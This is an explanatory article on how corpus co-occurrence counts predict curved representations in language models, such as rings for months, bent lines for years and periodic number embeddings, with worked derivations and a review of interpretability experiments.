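# Predicting from corpus counts which concepts and number periods form curved representations in language models

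## Curved representations and the claim that counts predict them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the vectors for related words often form a recognisable shape. The twelve months lie on a ring in calendar order, and years lie along a bent line. The vectors for whole numbers contain components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. Researchers use the word manifold for a smooth curve or surface on which such vectors lie. Models develop these shapes during training, without engineers designing them. Several research groups now argue that the shapes follow from the training text, and that they can be calculated from counts of how often words appear, alone and near one another, before anyone looks inside a model.

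### Vectors, layers and counts

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so "May" starts from the same vector whether the sentence is about spring or permission.

The layers of the network then revise it. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on the token's own vector. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write the vector after layer l as a running total:

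hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

This total is called the residual stream. GPT-2-XL adds to it 48 times before predicting a word. A vector taken from any point along the way is a representation, and a late one can differ a lot from the embedding it started from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2-XL in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* and found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months come closer to a circle from layer to layer.

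Co-occurrence counts come from the text alone and record how often each pair of words appears close together, say within four words of each other. In an example table from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" five times. Each row of the table is a crude vector for its word. Raw counts largely reflect how common the words are, so the theories start from a normalised table, M*, which records how much more or less often each pair occurs than expected by chance.

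### Describing a shape in many dimensions

Each representation in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 entries. Nobody can see a shape in that many dimensions, so researchers use four tools to describe one.

The Gram matrix is a table of inner products. To get the inner product of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. Suppose four months sat in a plane at January (1, 0), April (0, 1), July (−1, 0) and October (0, −1). Their Gram matrix would be:

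| | Jan | Apr | Jul | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Apr | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Jul | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oct | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place, because each entry depends only on how many months lie between the pair. Inner products determine every length and angle, so the table specifies the shape, except for how it is rotated or reflected. The argument from counts to shapes depends on this table having the same format as a co-occurrence table, with one entry per pair of words.

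Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that carries most of the remaining variance, and so on. The four months above need two components, which carry equal variance. The vectors for the twelve real months, once centred on their average, span at most eleven dimensions whatever the model has learned, so the useful evidence is how the variance is spread across components. A ring gives two leading components with similar variance, and a month's coordinates on them are the cosine and sine of its place in the year. For a bent line of years, the first component runs from the earliest year to the latest, and the second separates the middle years from both ends.

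A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds the results. Researchers adjust the weights until the output matches some property, such as a city's latitude. A probe for a ring has two outputs, the cosine and sine of the position around the ring. With enough weights, a probe can fit its training examples perfectly even if the vectors contain no information about the property, so its score on examples not used to set the weights is the one that matters.

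The Fourier transform detects repetition along an ordered list, here the list of numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, apply it to the embeddings e(n) of the first N numbers:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N−1

The exponential term goes round a circle ν times per step. The terms of the sum add together if the embeddings repeat every 1/ν steps, and mostly cancel otherwise. For example, ten numbers might have embeddings with a single entry, +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. At ν = 1/2 the exponential also alternates between +1 and −1, so all ten products equal 1 and the power |F|² is 10. At the other nine frequencies the power is zero. Such a peak is called a Fourier spike, and this one is at period 2. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and Fu and colleagues add the power over all of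 them.

### The rings

Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal vectors to explain what it computes, had long worked with the hypothesis that a model stores each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (first circulated in 2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that need more than one direction.

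They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a representation as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If a model stores something as a circle, the dictionary should contain many vectors pointing in neighbouring directions in one plane. So they grouped the dictionary vectors by the angles between them, rebuilt the model's representations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result. In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, three of the groups formed circles, one each for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had the weekday and month circles.

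As well as inspecting plots, Engels and colleagues scored every group on whether its points could be split into two independent features, or into features that never occur together. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component corresponded to something like intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The search found few other interpretable shapes, and the paper leaves open whether the method missed them or few exist. A theory that predicted which concepts should be curved would help to settle this.

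To test whether models use the circles, the team wrote 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10, roughly what guessing would yield, so having the circles is evidently not enough to calculate with them.

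In the two models that could do the task, the team trained a circular probe on the top five principal components of the representation of the day or month in the prompt. They then changed the representation's position on the circle to that of another day or month, set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts, and let the model finish. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt with that other day or month. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the representation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer followed the point's angle.

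This is good evidence that the models read the day from the ring, but it does not show that they do the sum there. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does not do the sum on its ring. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 by the mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. Its ring is present at the word "August" throughout the layers. At the final token, where the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, a circular probe finds no reliable ring until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the layer-18 state for "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. The reverse transplant tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. On this evidence, the ring holds the input and later the output, and the model does the addition in between using a different geometry.

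A further doubt is whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early" on a given day sits slightly towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after, as if the ring were a continuous clock. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found them small. Explicit clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, against gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. This is a reason not to read much into the curve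 drawn between the days. It does not much weaken the claim about counts, because a corpus supplies counts for seven words and a prediction from them fixes only seven points.

Zhou and colleagues found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pre-trained models, and showed that the same network does not develop them when trained on addition from random starting weights. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found colours arranged in a cycle of hues and twentieth-century years on what looked like a logarithmic scale, with recent years further apart. Finding such regularities in different models suggested a common cause in the text.

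### Three predictions

The claim that counts explain these shapes comes in three parts, which can fail separately.

One part of the claim is about which groups of words form which shape. How often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that under this symmetry a word-embedding model, a simple model that learns only from co-occurrence, must place the months on a closed loop. A sequence with two ends, such as the years, gives an open, bent line, and places on a map give a curved sheet. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that gives a sphere for objects in the night sky. The proofs do not cover large language models. Experiments have found the same shapes in those models, but how far this finding holds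 is the main question.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) separately found the month ring and illustrated it without a language model. They cut Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded, as a zero or one, whether each chunk contains each of the twelve month names. Principal component analysis of the resulting twelve columns puts the months on a circle.

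For numbers, the prediction is that a model's embeddings will have the same periods as the corpus frequencies of the number tokens. Fu and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to these frequencies and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The embeddings of every trained model they examined also have spikes at these periods. This prediction uses one count per number rather than counts of word pairs, so it could be right even if the theory of rings were wrong.

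The last part concerns how many dimensions each concept receives. The co-occurrence table can be split into independent patterns, called eigenmodes, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. For the months, the eigenmodes come mostly in pairs. The first pair is a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, the next pair completes two, and so on, with each pair usually weaker than the one before. As Storan and colleagues explain, a word-embedding model with a limited number of dimensions keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. The months form a flat circle in two dimensions, and adding a third bends the circle into the outline of a saddle. The same ranking should apply across concepts, so a concept with weak patterns should lose its finer structure first.

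### Predicted curves and fitted curves

Published plots often show a smooth curve through a model's vectors. Such a curve is a test of the claim that counts predict curved representations only if the corpus produced the curve.

Karkada and colleagues measured how often words for months and years co-occur in Wikipedia and estimated how fast this declines with distance in time. They calculated the curve from that estimate and used the vectors of Gemma 2 2B only for comparison. The calculation fixed the order of the words, the number of turns in the curve and the relative strength of its components before the comparison, which could have shown any of them to be wrong.

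Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the model's vectors rather than from corpus counts. They describe the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J as a helix, a straight line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They took the first three periods from the spectrum of the vectors, and added 100 partly because it is prominent there and partly because people count in base ten. They then fitted the helix's 900 coefficients to the vectors by linear regression. The fit alone is little evidence of where the helix comes from. The paper tests, with some success, whether the model uses it. Replacing the real vector with the fitted helix largely preserves the model's ability to add, while using a helix fitted to the numbers in random order does not.

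Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, likewise fitted a smooth curve to the average weekday and month vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. A flexible curve can run through seven points in nearly any arrangement, so the evidence again comes from the effects of moving representations, not from the fit itself. At layer 28, near the output, moving a representation along the curve shifted the model's answer from one day to the next in order, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. Gupta and colleagues repeated the movement at layer 2 and saw the answer change in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and switching rapidly in between.

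Some comparisons fall between the two kinds. For their map of US states, Karkada and colleagues chose the two parameters of the co-occurrence formula by eye, though they report that the result barely depends on them. Storan and colleagues predicted the arrangement of musical chords from counts in Bach's chorales, and the prediction matched chord embeddings built from the same counts with an average cosine of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. They also report 0.91 for ChordBERT, a neural network trained on chord sequences, but there they used the Gram matrix of the network's own vectors instead of corpus counts. The 0.91 therefore measures how symmetric ChordBERT's representations are and doesn't show whether counts from the chorales could have predicted them.

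## From word counts to a predicted shape

The same calculation predicts both the rings and the bent lines by turning a corpus into coordinates for each word. It counts how often pairs of words occur together, compares each count with the count expected by chance, splits the resulting table into eigenmodes and rescales them. For words spaced evenly along a cycle or a line, the last two steps reduce to a formula that can be worked out by hand.

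### Counting pairs and correcting for chance

Karkada and colleagues count how often pairs of words co-occur in English Wikipedia. They keep only the 25,000 most frequent words, which leaves 2.72 billion words of running text. Two words co-occur if they are at most 16 places apart. Adjacent words add 16 to the pair's total, words two places apart add 15, and so on down to 1. For example, the phrase "from March to June" adds 15 to the total for March and June.

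These weights imitate word2vec, a word-embedding program that Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013. For each word, word2vec picks a window size at random, so it includes near neighbours more often than distant ones. Karkada and colleagues report that their results do not depend strongly on this choice of weights.

Dividing each total by the sum of all totals gives Pᵢⱼ, the share of the pairs that consists of words i and j. Adding Pᵢⱼ over every j gives Pᵢ, the share of word i. If words fell into the text at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal Pᵢ times Pⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

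M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the observed and chance values. The formula simplifies to 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r = Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ), so it depends only on r. Linguists have long used the logarithm of r, called pointwise mutual information (PMI).

| Observed share ÷ chance share | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
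| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

The two measures are nearly equal for word pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, because PMI equals M* + M*³/12 plus smaller terms. They differ more at the extremes, since M* stays between −2 and 2 but PMI is minus infinity for any pair that never occurs together. A large vocabulary contains many such pairs.

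### From the table to vectors

An eigenmode of the table is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only scaled when the table is multiplied by it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. The four-month table from earlier has rows (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and their negatives. Multiplying it by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so this list is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 2. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenmode with eigenvalue 2. The other two eigenvalues are zero.

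To get word vectors, Karkada and colleagues scale each eigenmode by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue:

Wᵢμ = Φᵢμ · √|λμ|

Here Φᵢμ is the entry for word i in the μ-th eigenmode, rescaled so that the mode's squared entries add up to 1, and Wᵢμ is the μ-th coordinate of the vector for word i. In the four-month example, rescaling turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0), and multiplying by √2 restores (1, 0, −1, 0). Together, the two modes give the coordinates of the four points that produced the table, with January at (1, 0).

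Each mode is scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue because an inner product multiplies two vectors, so the scaling enters twice and the inner products reproduce the table. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), had already found that this scaling gave better word vectors than applying the whole eigenvalue to one side of the product, but could not explain why.

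### Why training arrives at the same vectors

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word without building the table. It uses one when the word is at the centre of a window and the other when the word is in another word's context. It takes a real pair from the text and some random pairs, then adjusts the vectors so that the inner product x rises for the real pair and falls for the random ones. It treats 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as the probability that a pair is real.

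Levy and Goldberg worked out which inner products would be best after training on the whole corpus. Suppose a pair appears 30 times as a real pair and 10 times as a random pair. The best estimate of the probability that it is real is then 3/4, which requires an inner product x with eˣ = 3. In general, eˣ should equal the number of real appearances divided by the number of random ones. This makes x the PMI of the pair minus the logarithm of the number of random pairs drawn per real pair. If the program draws one random pair for each real one, that logarithm is zero.

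The result holds only if every inner product can take its best value independently, which requires vectors with very many dimensions. Practical models have a few hundred, so they can only approximate the PMI table, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which approximation training finds. Training does not find the one with the smallest squared error, which uses much of its capacity to fit rare pairs whose PMI tends towards minus infinity.

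Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a way round this by simplifying the training objective before solving it. Training starts from small vectors, so the inner products are close to zero, and near zero a parabola approximates the penalty for each pair well. Leaving out constants, a real pair costs x²/4 − x and a random pair costs x²/4 + x. Weighted by how often each kind appears, the total for words i and j is:

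Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)x = Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ, so the best x is exactly M*ᵢⱼ. The factor multiplying x becomes the denominator in the definition of M*ᵢⱼ.

The penalty grows as (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)(x − M*ᵢⱼ)²/4 away from this best value, so errors on frequent pairs are penalized more heavily. With unequal weights, nobody knows a general formula for the best low-dimensional solution. The team therefore reweights the pairs so that all of them count equally. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem then implies that the best d-dimensional vectors use the d strongest eigenmodes of M*, provided that their eigenvalues are positive. The reweighting is an approximation, but it has some basis in word2vec, which also plays down frequent words, for instance by skipping many of their occurrences.

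To check both simplifications, the team trained 200-dimensional models with a 10,000-word vocabulary on two billion words of Wikipedia, and scored them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Ordinary word2vec got 68.0% right. Vectors calculated directly from the eigenmodes of M* got 66.3%, and vectors calculated the same way from PMI got 8.4%. The choice of table evidently matters a lot, even though the two tables nearly agree for most moderate ratios.

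Analogies test whether four words form a parallelogram, so they are only indirect evidence about curves. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) trace the parallelograms to the same kind of table, for words that differ in two-valued attributes, such as male or female. Curves appear when the attribute is continuous, such as the time of year.

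Karkada, Simon and colleagues also worked out how training proceeds. Starting from very small random vectors, the model learns the eigenmodes one at a time. Each mode grows along an S-shaped curve until the variance it contributes equals its eigenvalue λ, which takes time roughly proportional to 1/λ. The model therefore learns strong patterns first, and stopping early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

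The derivation does not extend to large language models because they predict each token from all the preceding text, so their training objective involves long sequences as well as pairs. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses this objective in a simplified setting where each context has its own vector, which training can set freely. It also finds that word vectors follow the strongest patterns in a table and that the strongest patterns are learned first. But its table has a row for each word and a column for each context, and records only whether the word ever follows that context. How often the word does so has no effect in the limit of very long training, which is the case the paper analyses.

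### A closed cycle gives rings

The full table has 25,000 rows. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that its strongest eigenmodes correspond to broad topics such as biography, government and geography. A ring of months appears only when one analyzes the months separately. This is valid if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, because the inner products among the months are then the 144 entries of M* for pairs of months, regardless of the other 24,988 words.

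The ring comes from the symmetry described earlier, called translation symmetry. Karkada and colleagues write it as M*ᵢⱼ = C(distance between i and j), where the function C is the kernel. January–March, June–August and November–January must all have the same entry because the months in each pair are two months apart. Some months may be more common than others, since M* already corrects for that.

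The twelve-by-twelve table then has the shifting rows of the four-month table, with the last entry of each row wrapping round to the front of the next. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Cosines and sines are eigenmodes of every such table whose entries also treat the two directions alike. To see why, number the months j = 0 to 11 and give each the value cos(θj). Row j of the table multiplies the months j + m and j − m by the same number, because both are m months away. Their cosines add up to

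cos(θ(j + m)) + cos(θ(j − m)) = 2 cos(θm) · cos(θj)

The factor 2 cos(θm) does not depend on j, so each interval m contributes a fixed multiple of cos(θj). Summing over the whole row therefore gives cos(θj) times a constant, which makes cos(θj) an eigenmode. The same argument works for sin(θj), with the same constant.

Because the months wrap around, the wave must be back where it started after twelve steps, so θ can only take values that give a whole number of cycles per year. Zero cycles gives a constant, and subtracting the average month removes it. One to five cycles give a cosine and a sine each, and six cycles gives a single pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, for a total of eleven components.

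Proposition 1 of Karkada and colleagues states this for any evenly spaced set of words that wraps round:

w̄ᵢ = √(2/|S|) · [√λ₁ cos(k₁xᵢ), √λ₁ sin(k₁xᵢ), √λ₂ cos(k₂xᵢ), √λ₂ sin(k₂xᵢ), …]

- S is the set of words, and |S| is how many there are.
- xᵢ is the position of word i, on a scale where the whole cycle runs from −1 to 1. Neighbouring months are 1/6 apart.
- w̄ᵢ is the vector for word i, written in principal components after subtracting the average.
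- Each k is a frequency, equal to π times a whole number. For positions with several coordinates, k has one whole number for each, and kx is an inner product.
- Each λ is the eigenvalue for its frequency. It is the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel, the sum of C(distance from x to 0) · cos(kx) over all positions x.

When |S| is even, the alternating pattern has one component instead of two, and for it 1/|S| replaces 2/|S|.

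The cosine and sine in a pair have the same eigenvalue, so they have equal variance and together trace a circle. Any rotation of the circle fits equally well, so the theory does not determine which month lies on which axis.

For the months to appear in calendar order around the leading circle, the table needs both symmetry and a kernel that gives the slowest wave the largest λ. Suppose we had only January, April, July and October, and months half a year apart co-occurred often while neighbours co-occurred only at chance, with a first row of, say, (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The table would still be circulant, but the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.5 and the circle only 0.5, so January would land close to July, and April close to October.

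### Twelve months, worked through

An exponential kernel meets this need. In it, the excess over chance falls by a constant proportion with each further month. On a cycle there is a complication, since a mention of January near April may refer to the January three months before or the one nine months after, or to one in another year. Karkada and colleagues add up all of these:

C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2n| / s), summed over all whole numbers n

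Here Δx is the distance between two months, the 2 is the length of the cycle, and s sets how quickly the association fades. Corollary 2 gives the resulting coordinates as

w̄ᵢ = √(2/|S|) · [a₁ cos(k₁xᵢ), a₁ sin(k₁xᵢ), a₂ cos(k₂xᵢ), a₂ sin(k₂xᵢ), …]

with kₙ = πn. The amplitude aₙ gives the radius of the ring that turns n times a year, apart from a factor common to all rings. As the number of words grows without limit, its square approaches

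aₙ² = 2s / (1 + s²kₙ²)

When s = 1, each term in the sum falls to 37% of its value over half a year. For one cycle a year, k = π and a² = 2/(1 + 9.87) = 0.184. For two cycles, k = 2π and a² = 2/(1 + 39.5) = 0.049. For three cycles, k = 3π and a² = 2/(1 + 88.8) = 0.022. The one-cycle ring therefore has about 3.7 times the variance of the two-cycle ring and 8.3 times that of the three-cycle ring.

These are values for infinitely many words, as if the corpus had a name for every instant of the year. For a finite number L of words the paper gives an exact expression:

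aₙ² = (2/L) · (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2kₙ/L) + q²), where q = exp(−2/(sL))

With L = 12 and s = 1, q is 0.846, and the ratios fall to about 3.5 and 6.9. The finer patterns gain strength because some waves are indistinguishable when sampled at only twelve points. For example, a wave with seven cycles a year has the same values at the twelve months as one with five, up to a change of sign, so its strength adds to that of the five-cycle pattern.

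| Cycles per year | Variance per component, infinitely many words | Variance per component, twelve months | Share of total variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2% |

(The two middle columns take the one-cycle ring as 1.)

The first two components therefore form a circle and account for about three-fifths of the variance. The next component is a wave with two cycles a year. With January at position 0, it is high in January and July and low in April and October, which produces the saddle.

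Over a wide range of s, the ratio between the one-cycle and two-cycle rings follows mainly from the kernel's exponential form. The ratio approaches 4 for a kernel that fades very slowly and is still 3.1 at s = 0.5 in the many-word limit. It drops close to 1 only for kernels that fade within a month or so. A model that matches the ratio is therefore evidence that the association between months fades roughly exponentially, but only weak evidence of how fast.

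Karkada and colleagues find that the exponential kernel fits the Wikipedia data for months well except on the table's diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. They point out that changing all the diagonal entries by the same amount adds that amount to every eigenvalue, which doesn't change the eigenmodes or their order. But it does change the ratios between eigenvalues. If the true diagonal entries were 0.05 lower than the kernel's, the ratio of 3.5 would become 3.9. The order of the rings is therefore a more reliable prediction than their exact relative size.

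### An open sequence gives a bent line

The years from 1700 to 2020 do not wrap around. Their table can still have the same entry for all pairs a given number of years apart, but the cosine argument fails at the ends. It requires each word to have one partner m steps ahead and another m steps behind, and 1700 has none behind it.

For the exponential kernel C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/s), Karkada and colleagues solve the problem anyway. They treat the years as a continuous line from x = −1 to x = 1, so that an eigenmode becomes a curve φ(x). The exponential kernel has the convenient property that subtracting s² times its second derivative from it leaves zero everywhere except at distance zero. Applying this operation to both sides of the eigenmode equation turns it into

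φ″(x) = −k²φ(x) + constant

This is the equation of a vibrating string, apart from the constant, which comes from subtracting the average year. Its solutions are again sines and cosines. Conditions at the two ends of the line decide which frequencies can occur, whereas on a cycle the curve must join up with itself, so only whole numbers of cycles are allowed. Before centring, the condition at the right-hand end is φ′(1) = −φ(1)/s, so a curve that is positive there must slope downwards, at a rate that depends on s.

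Proposition 3 gives the resulting coordinates:

w̄ᵢ = [a₁ sin(k₁xᵢ), a₂ cos(k₂xᵢ), a₃ sin(k₃xᵢ), a₄ cos(k₄xᵢ), …]

Each sine or cosine is first shifted to have a mean of zero and rescaled to have a variance of 1. The squared amplitudes follow the same rule as before, aₙ² = 2s/(1 + s²kₙ²), but the frequencies now satisfy

- kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(s·kₙ) for odd n
- kₙ = nπ/2 + arctan[kₙ / (1 + s(1 + s)kₙ²)] for even n

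Since kₙ appears on both sides of the equation, one has to find it numerically, for example by guessing a value, computing the right-hand side and repeating with the result. For s = 1, the first four frequencies are 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 and 6.36. Waves with these frequencies complete about 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles over the whole span of years.

The strongest component is thus about two-thirds of a sine wave, and the next is roughly one full cosine wave. Plotting the two against each other gives an arch. For s = 1, the first component peaks about three-quarters of the way from the middle year to the last, then falls by a tenth. The condition at the ends causes some turning back for every s, so the predicted arch hooks slightly inward at its tips.

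The variances also distinguish the line from a ring. With s = 1, the first component has 2.3 times the variance of the second, whereas the two would be equal for a ring. Together they account for about 65% of the total variance, and further components add ripples.

Neither formula covers places on a map, which are unevenly spaced. For US states, Karkada and colleagues assume a kernel and compute the eigenmodes numerically. They expect the strongest patterns to vary slowly across the country, by analogy with the evenly spaced case.

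### Where the assumptions fail

All three results assume that the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the rank of M*, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues describe this as the case of one dimension per word, or 25,000 for their vocabulary. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions, so the months must compete for them with every other pattern in the language. The results also assume exact symmetry. Wikipedia's many articles on the world wars break it for the years around those wars, and the double meaning of "May" breaks it for the months.

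The assumption that no eigenvalue is negative fails badly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues calculated all 10,000 eigenvalues of M* for their Wikipedia vocabulary, and only 4,795 were zero or above. Negative eigenvalues are a problem because a matrix of inner products among a set of vectors cannot have any.

A table of two words shows the difficulty. Suppose each word co-occurs with the other more than chance but with itself only at chance, which is plausible since words seldom appear in their own contexts:

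| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Its entries can't be the inner products of any pair of vectors. A's vector would have an inner product of 0 with itself, and so a length of zero, which would make its inner product with B's vector 0 instead of 1.

Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, had already offered an explanation of how word2vec can represent negative eigenvalues. They assumed that word vectors are random draws from a Gaussian distribution and that a rotation or reflection turns each one into its context vector. Under these assumptions, the PMI table resembles a table of random numbers, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A word's context vector is then its word vector with the signs of about half the coordinates flipped. Real word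 vectors are not random, so the argument probably describes the many weak eigenmodes better than the few strong ones that carry meaning.

A model that uses one vector per word for both roles cannot learn the negative modes. Karkada, Simon and colleagues consider this harmless in their own models, which have 200 dimensions and thousands of positive modes to fill them. It matters more for the propositions about months and years, which assume that the model reproduces the entire table.

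The repair that Karkada and colleagues propose gives each word two vectors, as word2vec does. They split M* into M⁺ − M⁻, where M⁺ contains the modes with positive eigenvalues and M⁻ the modes with negative ones, with their signs reversed. The model can now reproduce M* by flipping signs in the context vectors only. The inner products among the word vectors themselves are then not M* but its matrix absolute value:

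|M*| = M⁺ + M⁻

This operation changes the sign of each negative eigenvalue, not of each negative entry, and it can alter the table a lot. In the two-word example, |M*| has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the word vectors for A and B are at right angles even though the two words co-occur well above chance. The association appears only between A's word vector and B's context vector.

For the rings to remain, the months' entries in M⁺ and in M⁻ must each depend only on the interval between months, with kernels C⁺ and C⁻. The three results then hold with C⁺ + C⁻ as the kernel. In the Wikipedia counts, both M⁺ and M⁻ show this symmetry for months and for years.

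This repair requires separating C⁺ from C⁻, which takes the eigenmodes of the table for all 25,000 words, while the kernel of M* requires only the counts for the months. To keep the calculation simple, Karkada and colleagues still use the kernel of M*, which is C⁺ − C⁻, in their main predictions. They acknowledge that the predicted shapes therefore usually have the wrong overall size, but report that the frequencies and relative strengths of the components still appear to be right.

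The symmetry of a closed cycle guarantees that the word vectors have the frequencies predicted from M*, whatever the kernel, but nothing guarantees the predicted relative strengths. For example, the one-cycle ring might have an eigenvalue of 1.0 in M⁺ and 0.1 in M⁻, and the two-cycle ring 0.4 and 0.1. The kernel of M* would then predict a ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, or 3, while the ratio in the word vectors would be 1.1 to 0.5, or 2.2.

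Even in a word-embedding model, the counts determine a round ring only if we also make a less visible assumption about how training begins. Each word has two vectors, so training can reach the same inner products in many ways. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to match leaves the objective unchanged, but would turn a circle into an ellipse. The paper excludes this by assuming that a random rotation or reflection relates the context vectors to the word vectors at the start of training. Gradual training from there keeps the two sets in balance.

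## Months, years and places: predicted against learned geometry

Karkada and colleagues tested the formulas on four sets of words: the twelve months, the 365 calendar dates, the years from 1700 to 2020 and the 48 contiguous US states. The predicted shapes resemble the learned ones in every case, but for most comparisons the paper shows side-by-side plots without a similarity score.

### The design of the tests

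The team compared every prediction with word embeddings made from English Wikipedia. They also compared the shapes predicted for months, years and states, but not dates, with representations in Gemma 2 2B.

The word embeddings come from the co-occurrence table described earlier. The team took the November 2023 version of Wikipedia and dropped articles of fewer than 200 words, which left 3.37 million. They also deleted numbers containing commas or decimal points. This removes "1,776" but keeps "1776", so fewer of the remaining four-digit numbers are quantities. The team calculated the vectors directly from the eigenmodes of M* instead of running word2vec on the text.

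The predictions for months, dates and years start from the same counts as the word embeddings but use less of the information in them. The shape predicted for the months depends on the counts only through a single number, s, which sets how quickly the association between months fades, while the embeddings depend on the counts for all 25,000 words. A match between the two means that a very simple kernel summarises the relevant counts well and that the negative eigenvalues cause little error. No model was trained, so the match is not evidence about training.

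Gemma 2 2B provides a harder test. Google trained it to predict the next token, on a corpus that the team did not count. The team gave it prompts of three kinds:

- "The month of the year is January"
- "In the year 1776"
- "The location of the US state New York"

They recorded the representation at the last token of each prompt after each of the model's 26 layers. Within a set, the prompts differ only in the month, year or state, so any difference between two representations comes from that word. For the states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns a whole text into one vector of 768 entries.

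| Words | Basis of the prediction | Compared with | Form of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Exponential kernel fitted to counts | Word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B | Plots |
| 365 dates | Exponential kernel fitted to counts | Word embeddings | Plots |
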